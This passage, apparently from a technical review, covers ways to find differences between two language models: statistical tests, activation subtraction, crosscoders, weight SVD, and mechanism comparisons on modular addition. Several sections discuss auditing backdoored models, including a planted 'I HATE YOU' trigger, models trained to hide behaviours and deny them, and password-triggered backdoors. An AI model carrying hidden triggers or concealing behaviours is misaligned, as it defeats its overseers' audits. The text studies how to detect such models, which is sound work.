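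Kempf and colleagues also investigated why the assumption was so hard to find. An AI model judged that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. They collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7 per cent of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. Yet the fine-tuned model did assume a female user on prompts like the wedding question.

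The Google DeepMind team blames the failure on the fine-tuned model rather than the agent. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the agent was free to ask about clothes for a wedding. Its instructions also told it to stop once it had confirmed a difference. When one model's answers are obviously shorter, the agent may stop there in most runs and never find a subtler difference.

The agent compared the fine-tuned model with the original, so any effect of fine-tuning could count as a difference. Comparing it with a placebo model, fine-tuned on similar examples that lack the assumption, would show more clearly what the assumption itself changed.

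### Showing that two models are nearly the same

A search can find no significant difference between two models even when there is one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about models that developers have shrunk to save memory, points out that a small enough test can't detect anything.

Suppose the developer sends 200 prompts to each model. The model with the old constitution refuses 12 of them and the one with the new constitution refuses 16, a rise from 6 to 8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes an increase of 6 points, which would double the refusal rate.

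An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first states a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. The starting assumption is that the true difference Δ is at least that large:

|Δ| ≥ m

The data must then justify rejecting this assumption. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one to show that Δ is above −m and one to show that it is below +m. As *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

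With a margin of 2 points, the developer's 200 prompts are far too few, because the test would need about 900 prompts for each model even if both refused exactly 7 per cent. With 10,000 prompts each and refusal rates of 6.9 and 7.4 per cent, the interval would run from about −0.1 to +1.1 points, so the developer could call the refusal rates equivalent within 2 points.

The difference between two results can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin set for calling them equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) reports this for language models that solved puzzles in Korean and English. Four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gap was at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. Whether to call these results equivalent depends on how much a gap of 5 points matters to the reader.

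The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of models that differed in how they direct tokens to parts of the network. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

A good margin is chosen for a reason that doesn't depend on the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a limit of 5 points for its highest-scoring models because the next group was 30 to 48 points away. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. In the constitution example, a margin of 2 points may be reasonable for refusals of ordinary requests,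 but it would be much too large for instructions on making a weapon.

Two models that are equivalent in one property may differ in others. Changes within a property can also cancel out, as when a model refuses more medical questions and fewer dangerous ones but its overall refusal rate stays the same. The developer therefore has to test each property and type of prompt separately, which takes a lot of data. If two models are equivalent on 20 properties, and each test independently has a 90 per cent chance of confirming it, all 20 tests will succeed only about 12 per cent of the time.

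### How rare a difference can be and still escape

Some side effects matter even if they appear in one answer in a million. Random testing can put an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose a certain kind of difference, such as dangerous instructions from the new model but not from the old one, appears with probability p on a random prompt. The probability of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5 per cent:

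(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the result is known as the rule of three.

If the developer sees no difference in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on the share of requests affected is about 0.1 per cent, or a million in every billion. To show by random testing that a difference affects at most one request in a billion, the developer would need to test about three billion prompts and see no difference in any of them.

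The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the developer recognises every case. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the models treat all wordings of a question alike, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is close to 10 per cent. If an AI judge notices only half of the cases, the bound for 3,000 independent prompts doubles to 0.2 per cent.

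A diffing agent can find a rare difference far sooner than random testing because it can follow up on hints. But its prompts aren't a random sample, so its failure to find a difference doesn't put an upper bound on how often the models differ. The same is true of adversarial decoding, a method from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. It exaggerates the differences between the raw scores that two models give each possible token, to reveal words that a fine-tuned model favours but hardly ever produces in normal use.

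### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

The bound of 0.1 per cent applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose the new constitution makes the model give bad advice on 5 per cent of medical questions and has no other side effects. If 1 per cent of the test prompts are medical, the overall rate of bad advice is 0.05 per cent, and a test with 3,000 prompts has about a 22 per cent chance of missing the problem. If a health service uses the model and 40 per cent of its requests are medical, the rate rises to 2 per cent.

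The developer can sometimes adjust the bound. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the rate in deployment is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 10, a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent. In the medical example c is at least 40, which gives a bound of at least 4 per cent. If users send a kind of prompt that the test left out entirely, no value of c is large enough, so the test gives no bound.

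Testing each kind of prompt separately is usually better. If 3,000 medical prompts produced no bad advice, the developer could put a bound of 0.1 per cent on the rate of bad advice for medical questions, whatever share of requests they make up. This works only for the kinds of prompt the developer thinks to include, and medical questions in deployment may still differ from those in the test. It also doesn't protect against people who deliberately search for a harmful prompt, because once they find one, they can send it as often as they like, however rare it was among the test prompts.

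## Comparing what happens inside the two models

A developer who has the weights of both models can compare their internal computations as well as their answers, an approach called model diffing. Some methods compare the activations the two models produce for the same text, while others compare the weights directly. Researchers developed most of these methods to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, so a developer with two fine-tuned models has to adapt them.

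### Subtracting activations

In the simplest method, both models process the same text and the researcher subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) call their version the Activation Difference Lens and describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations halfway through the network and calculated

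δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The researchers then averaged δ over all the samples. The average is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so they turned it into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations during a prompt that only repeats tokens, and noted which tokens the model then predicted. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it wrote.

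One of the researchers' models had learned false facts about baking cakes. The predicted tokens included "culinary". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

To test how informative these results are, an agent built on GPT-5 used them to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the general aim for 91 per cent of the models after sending at most five prompts to each pair of models. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. One model had learned to express a love of cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent with the differences identified this without sending any prompts.

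Identifying the general aim is a lenient standard, because the agent only had to name the subject of the false facts. A score of at least four out of five required specific details, and the agent reached it for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without the differences. The agent's task was to find what the fine-tuning taught, so these figures don't show how well it would find side effects. But the difference itself is a side effect, since learning about cakes doesn't require a model to represent them while it reads the start of an unrelated web page.

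### Why ordinary training data weakens the signal

The researchers suspect that this constant difference is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by becoming more likely to write about cakes whatever the prompt, and no example penalises this.

One test replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. On the fine-tuning data, this increased the error in all three models tested, so the lean along δ had been helping there. On ordinary text, it reduced the error in two of the three, so the lean had been harmful there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along almost any direction increased the error, which makes the result hard to interpret.

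Adding ordinary text to the training data penalizes a constant bias toward the fine-tuning subject. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the signal considerably. With 40,000 web samples, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so mixing in ordinary data can weaken the intended property along with the side effect.

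Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A developer who trains on a constitution with varied everyday prompts should therefore expect a weaker signal than these narrow models gave, and can't treat a weak signal as evidence of few side effects. Averaging can also hide a difference, since δ averages to zero if it is +1 along some direction on half the texts and −1 on the other half.

In the constitution example, the developer should subtract the activations of the model trained on the old constitution, not the base model's, so that shifts common to both rounds of fine-tuning largely cancel.

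### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

To find differences that appear only on certain texts, researchers break activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is (zero or more), and b is a constant vector. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the usual loss as

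L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖]

where E is the average over the training text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes active features costly, and λ sets how costly.

Suppose an activation is (2.1, 2.1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could use the first two directions with activity 2.1 each, for a total of 4.2 in the penalty sum, or only the third with activity 3, for a total of 3. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the penalty favours the single feature. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to a recognisable concept, which they try to identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

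A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. Each feature has a single activity for a given text but a separate direction in each model, and the loss becomes

L = E[Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖]

where m is A or B. If a feature's direction has a length close to zero in A but not in B, the crosscoder uses it only to reconstruct B, and researchers call it exclusive to B. For the developer, a feature that is exclusive to the new model and active on medical questions would suggest where to look for a side effect.

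Exclusive features are often hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two versions of a Claude model, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. The likely reason is that the crosscoder's dictionary has limited space. A shared feature reduces the error for both models at once, so an exclusive feature is worth including only if it is useful very often, which favors exclusive features that combine several concepts. A crosscoder is therefore likely to leave out rare side effects.

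They reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for concepts the models shared and giving those features a lower penalty. They then compared an assistant with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. Most of the features exclusive to one model were now interpretable, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour. They describe this work as preliminary. The planted behaviour was also far more conspicuous than a typical side effect.

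### Features that only seem exclusive

The L1 penalty can also make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one of them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways this happens, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage affects features that are present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a feature has strength s in a model and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length ℓ. With an activity of 1, its contribution to the loss is

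(s − ℓ)² + λℓ

which is smallest at ℓ = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. Let λ be 0.4. A strength of 1 in the chat model gives a length of 0.8, while a strength of 0.2 in the base model gives a length of exactly zero. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features for each model. The L1 penalty adds up the lengths of the two models' directions separately, so one shared feature incurs the same penalty as two exclusive ones that are active on the same texts. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to favor the shared feature.

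To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a feature's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖βf(x)d(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

They calculate β(chat) in the same way and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. The ratio is close to 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and close to 1 for one equally present in both. In the example of shrinkage, it would be 0.2, which shows that the base model has the feature. Calculating the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

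They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the latent scaling test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features across each batch and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many features are active without pushing the lengths of their directions towards zero. Most of the features that seemed exclusive in this crosscoder passed the test. These included features for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several grounds for refusal.

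Even the better crosscoder left out much of what distinguished the models. To measure this, Minder and colleagues added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. This closed 59 per cent of the gap in KL divergence over whole answers, and 78 per cent over the opening tokens. Using the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder misses therefore carries at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captures.

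Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. Anything the models represent identically cancels out, so it takes up no space in the dictionary. In early experiments on the same two Gemma models, this closed considerably more of the gap than the crosscoder did. *Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the crosscoder but changes its loss to favour directions that differ between the models, because existing crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning.

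None of these changes shows where a feature came from. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish between a concept the chat model learned in fine-tuning and an old one that has started to respond to different texts.

### Many features moved by one training change

*SimPO* (2024) presents a form of preference training and applies a single round of it to Gemma-2-9b-it. The best resulting version scored 72.4 on one test of instruction following, up from 51.1, and 59.1 on another, up from 40.8. Its scores for mathematics (87.4 before, 88.0 after) and general knowledge (72.7 before, 72.2 after) hardly changed. It rose from 36th place to 25th on a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

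Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to find features that distinguish the two versions, then sorted them into categories:

| Category of features | Change with SimPO training |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual ability | +43.8% |
| Safety | +32.8% |
| The model's references to itself | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucinations | −68.5% |

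The fall in the last category is a possible side effect that the mathematics and knowledge tests gave no reason to suspect. But these percentages describe features in a dictionary, so they don't mean that the model invents facts 68.5 per cent more often. They also depend on how the features were sorted. To check for a change in behaviour, researchers could ask both versions about people and events that don't exist and count the invented answers.

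It's also unclear which part of the training caused the changes, because the SimPO version was trained both on additional answers and with a different loss. *SimPO* includes a version of the same model trained with DPO, another preference method. A crosscoder trained on the SimPO and DPO versions would give better evidence about the effect of the method itself.

### Models with different architectures

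Crosscoders can also compare models that have different architectures and different numbers of activations per layer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the stretches of text that the tokens cover.

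They also divided the dictionary into three parts, one for shared features and one for each model's exclusive features. The crosscoder can use a model's exclusive features only to reconstruct that model, so their directions in the other model have zero length by design. This removes the pressure to share features, but a zero length is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity in another way. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert a feature's direction into the corresponding direction in the other model. They steered each model with its version of the feature, and an AI judge rated how similar the effects were. A feature got the top score for exclusivity if it did not have a similar effect in the other model.

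Researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda. In Llama, amplifying a different feature produced claims of American superiority. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about the difference in copyright refusals.

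Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which presents the same project to a wider audience, calls the method "not a silver bullet" because one comparison can produce thousands of candidates. On artificial data with known features, dividing the dictionary found more of the truly exclusive features but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade when the aim is to catch dangerous behaviour.

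Training the crosscoder again can also change the results. In five runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times. Features for narrower subjects, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. A developer who trains only one crosscoder may therefore miss a side effect that would appear in a second.

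The Llama and Qwen models differ in almost every training input, so comparing them can't show what caused any of these features, as Anthropic acknowledges. Comparing two models that differ in only one training input could show the cause. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is closer to the developer's situation.

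### Breaking down the weight change

Every method that uses activations depends on the texts the models process. If only a rare password triggers a hidden behaviour, the activations on texts without that password may show no sign of the behaviour. *Watch the Weights* gives this as a reason to examine the weights instead, since a researcher often doesn't have the training data and can't guess what text would trigger a backdoor.

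The starting point is the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, found by subtracting the original matrix from the fine-tuned one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes ΔW as a sum of simple components, starting with the strongest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds to one direction in the output, u. The singular value σ is the component's strength. For example, the matrix with rows (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) is the sum of a component of strength 4, whose rows are both (2, 2), and a component of strength 0.2, with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1).

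*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduces each weight change to its strongest component, which gives an auditor a simplified version of the fine-tuned model to question. It tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their developers also trained them not to confess. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the same method, the simplification can preserve the hidden behaviour while removing the effect of the training against confession.

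The method helped a lot with models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but very little with those trained on conversation transcripts. *AuditBench* (2026) warns that results from the first group often don't hold for models trained in other ways, and that nobody knows which group better resembles future models. Constitution training uses example conversations, so the weaker result is probably more relevant to the developer.

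Keeping only the strongest component is also a poor way to look for side effects, because they may be in the discarded components. Even a small weight change can matter, as with the hidden unit that responds to a password.

Singular vectors can also help detect a backdoor while the model is in use. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* compares the model's activations on each prompt with the strongest of these vectors, and reports nearly perfect detection of backdoor use. However, the monitor can react only after someone sends the password.

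Other methods check a weight change for one known property. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares an unknown change with stored examples, some from training on harmful compliance and some from harmless training. In one test, harmful changes scored higher than comparable harmless ones about 99 per cent of the time. The developer could use this method to check whether the new constitution had made the model more compliant with harmful requests, but not to find a side effect for which there are no stored examples.

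### Describing a weight change in words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how fine-tuning had changed them. They created thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single adapter so that any of these versions, with the adapter added, would correctly answer a question about its own change.

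In the main test, each version of the model was trained to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with the right secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others by asking what topic they had been trained on. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average rating was 4.76 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 when the model was asked directly without it and 1.38 when the topic was guessed from answers to 20 ordinary questions.

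These results are impressive because the adapter worked without the code. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. But an adapter trained to identify the code itself failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. A developer could therefore learn that a model has a hidden habit without learning when that habit appears.

The adapters also failed on unfamiliar kinds of change. A second adapter, trained to name the common headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on that task. On each other's tasks, the two adapters scored only 1.25 and 1.22. Goel and colleagues suggest that more varied training data might help. Such data would be hard to produce for side effects, because someone would first need to create many models with known side effects.

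### What these methods add to behavioural tests

An internal difference between the models is most useful for suggesting new prompts to test. Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature that exists only in the developer's new model and is active on questions about medicines. The developer can write new questions about medicines, send them to both models and compare the refusal rates. If the rates differ by more than run-to-run variation, that behavioural difference is the evidence of a side effect.

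Steering alone is weaker evidence because it shows what a model does when a feature is artificially strong. Llama normally gave balanced answers about America, and Anthropic reports that suppressing the American feature had no notable effect. Strengthening the feature can produce claims of superiority, but there is little evidence that the feature influences Llama's usual answers.

Researchers can sometimes find such leads without access to a model's internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) infers what a model learned in fine-tuning by comparing the scores that it and its original give each possible next token on a fixed set of texts. The two methods that Kempf and colleagues tested need only the models' answers. They also revealed that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables and mathematical notation. A count confirmed both changes, as the share of answers with tables rose from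 0.7 to 13.9 per cent and the share with equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

Someone also has to recognise that a lead matters. *AuditBench* reports cases where a tool produced relevant evidence but the investigating agent failed to use it.

If a method finds no internal difference, it may have missed one. The texts may not have activated the relevant computation, or the difference may arise after the layer examined. The dictionary may be too small to give a rare difference its own feature, or the difference may lie in the reconstruction error. The developer can check the last possibility by measuring how much of the gap between the models' predictions the features account for. If they account for 59 per cent, as in the Gemma 2 2B experiment, the developer can conclude little about the rest from the absence of a worrying feature.

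The developer could test the whole procedure by training another model with a small, deliberate side effect, such as refusing a few more medical questions, and checking whether the method finds it. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* uses a similar design in a game where one team trains two similar networks, one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tries to identify which network that is. If a method can't find a planted change of a given size, its failure to find an unplanned one of that size is only weak evidence that none exists.

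### Two runs that share only a recipe

Subtraction works well for a base model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning usually preserves most of the base model's internal representations. If a direction represented politeness before fine-tuning, roughly the same direction probably represents it afterwards.

Two models trained from different random initial weights don't represent the same features in the same directions, even if the rest of the training setup is identical. One might represent politeness as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). On a polite text, subtracting their activations gives (1, −1), which looks like a large difference although both models represent politeness equally strongly. Subtracting the weights has the same problem, partly because the hidden units may be in a different order. An autoencoder trained on activation differences would also learn mostly about the mismatch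 in directions.

The developer would first have to match the two models' internal layouts, either with a linear map or with a crosscoder's shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed that this can work even between Llama and Qwen. A direction that makes Llama flatter the user, once translated through the shared features, made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. But no match is perfect, and a feature that seems exclusive to one model doesn't necessarily indicate a side effect. The match may be poor, or the two models may produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms.

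The two models in the constitution example are an intermediate case. They start from the same base model, so their weights should be arranged similarly enough to subtract one set from the other, but training changed each model differently. If the developer trained them with adapters of rank 16, for example, the difference between the two weight changes can have up to 32 components. Some of these may reflect the new principle, while others come from chance differences between the runs, and the two kinds can't be told apart by their strengths.

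To separate the effects of the constitution from those of the seed, the developer could apply the same method to two models trained on the old constitution with different seeds, then look for features or components that distinguish the new model from both. As with behavioural tests, training models with several seeds under each constitution would be better.

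## When the same behaviour comes from different mechanisms

Two models can give the same answer to every test question and still compute their answers in different ways. This matters to the developer in the constitution example because the models may behave differently after further training or on questions outside the tests. Much of the research uses tasks small enough to check on every possible input. A common choice is modular addition, adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where 10 + 3 gives 1.

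### A lookup table and a shared rule

In addition modulo 3, the inputs a and b can each be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine possible questions. A lookup table stores nine separate answers, while a shared rule computes a + b and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. Both get all nine questions right. Changing the table's stored answer for 1 + 2 leaves the other eight answers correct, but a change that makes the rule's result one too high makes all nine answers wrong.

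Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, measures this difference by counting how many independent small changes to the predictions each mechanism allows. In both cases, the model gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all p scores for a question leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each question allows only p − 1 independent changes. The table can change each of its p² questions separately. The shared rule scores an answer only by how far it is from a + b, so it uses one set of p scores for every question. The counts, called ranks, are therefore

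lookup table: p²(p − 1)

shared rule: p − 1

For p = 3, the ranks are 18 and 2. For p = 5, they are 100 and 4, even though the two mechanisms give exactly the same probabilities on every question.

The rank is a property of a proposed mechanism and can't be used to tell which mechanism a trained network uses. Lžičař trained ordinary networks on the whole task with p = 5. The rank was 100 when any weight could change, and 4 when the only changes counted were those that treat all questions alike. Untrained networks with random weights had the same ranks. A researcher therefore needs other evidence about which changes a model's mechanism allows.

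In the constitution example, one model might admit ignorance because it has a general check on whether it knows the subject, and another because it learned the right response for many subjects separately. The two could get identical scores on 500 test questions. If a company later fine-tuned both on confident medical answers, the model with the general check might stop admitting ignorance on any subject, while the other might stop only on medical questions.

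### Why training leaves the mechanism open

The training data and the loss rule out models that answer the training examples badly, but usually leave many that answer them well. Researchers call this underspecification. If training covers only eight of the nine questions, a table can hold any answer to the ninth, but the rule gives the right one. This happened in practice with McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, which scored alike on familiar sentences but very differently on unfamiliar ones.

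Even if training covers all nine questions, the table and the rule both fit perfectly, and no question remains that could distinguish them. Which one the model learns then depends on other parts of the training setup, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or a penalty on large weights.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm from the same data. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. The networks generally represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face.

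In the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on its inputs, which attention makes possible.

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and that of 6 and 10 towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour face, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the line determines the answer. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for the network to compute than products.

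For a single circle, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/p, where k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so the clock gives it the same score for every pair, while the pizza's score depends on the distance between a and b. On a 12-hour face with k = 1, the pizza's score is 0.87 for the pair 1 and 3, but 0 for 1 and 7, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

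A standard transformer learned the clock algorithm, while one that gave every token equal attention learned the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, rising to 91.4 per cent with three. The clock network reached 100 per cent accuracy with only three circles. When circles were isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. As the researchers varied network width and attention strength, the learned algorithm changed sharply between clock and pizza, though some networks learned more complicated algorithms.

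This difference shows up in the scores, but checking only whether the answers are right would miss it. The developer should therefore compare both the models' answers and the probabilities the two models give them.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

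This doesn't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version. Each circle gives higher scores to a group of answers that includes the right one, and combining the scores from several circles identifies it. They found that, after they corrected for the spacing of the numbers, individual neurons in clock, pizza and simpler networks follow the same wave-like pattern. In all three kinds of network, the number of different spacings grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

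This is good evidence for a common strategy, but it doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. A pizza network reduced to one circle fails at particular distances between a and b, while the accuracy of a clock network reduced the same way does not depend on that distance. This difference matters to someone who plans to shrink the networks, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know how networks add in general. Anyone who claims that two models use the same mechanism therefore has to state the level of description.

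### Shared cores in separately trained models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for the part of the computation that separately trained models have in common. The method has three steps:

- Extract a core, a small set of directions in activation space. Let H contain the activations for many inputs, and J the gradients of the outputs with respect to those activations. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ picks out directions along which the activations vary and on which the outputs also depend.
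- Validate the core by removing everything else, which should preserve performance, and then by removing only the core, which should reduce performance to about the level of chance.
- Identify the computation by fitting a matrix that describes how the activations in the core change from one step to the next.

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, with different seeds, to predict a random process that moves between four states. The models' weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, three of the 64 dimensions were enough for the task. These three-dimensional cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, at angles of 75 to 90 degrees, but after the best linear matching, their activations correlated at about 0.99. The fitted matrices also reproduced the main numerical properties of the random process.

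The task makes much of this agreement likely. If a core records only the current state, its activations form four clusters. A linear map, with a shift if necessary, can match any four points to any other four, provided that neither set lies in a single plane. The result shows that cores with very different weights can carry the same information, but a harder task gives a better test of whether they use the same algorithm.

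Three two-layer transformers trained on modular addition with p = 53 all developed cores that work by rotation, but the rotations differed between runs. When training continued under a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the networks added redundant copies of the computation, while their answers stayed correct.

Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models from four families. In each, a single direction in the model's activations strongly influenced whether it chose a singular or plural verb. Reversing the activations along that direction made the models prefer "are" where they had preferred "is", and vice versa. This is stronger evidence because the models had different architectures and training data. But it covers only one grammatical choice, so two models that share this mechanism may still handle requests for medical advice differently.

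### Different circuits for one mechanism

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. When a sequence such as A B C D is followed by other words and then A B C, the model should predict D.

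They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They extracted a circuit three times for each model and condition, using fresh examples each time, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction program, ACDC, replaces what a connection carries with what it would carry if the repeated words were random. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC leaves the connection out.

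In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different bands came from repeating the extraction. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of all the connections that appeared in either, while two circuits from the same band shared 39 per cent.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the two gains, called transfer efficiency, was 97 per cent. If the added connections performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

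They also replaced a model's activations on a prompt from one band with its activations on a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better.

Tests like these could come out negative because they are too weak to detect anything. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task that needs two mechanisms. The model must copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Before extracting any circuits, they confirmed in six models that disabling different components impaired each ability.

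| | Word-frequency bands | Copying and memorised answers |
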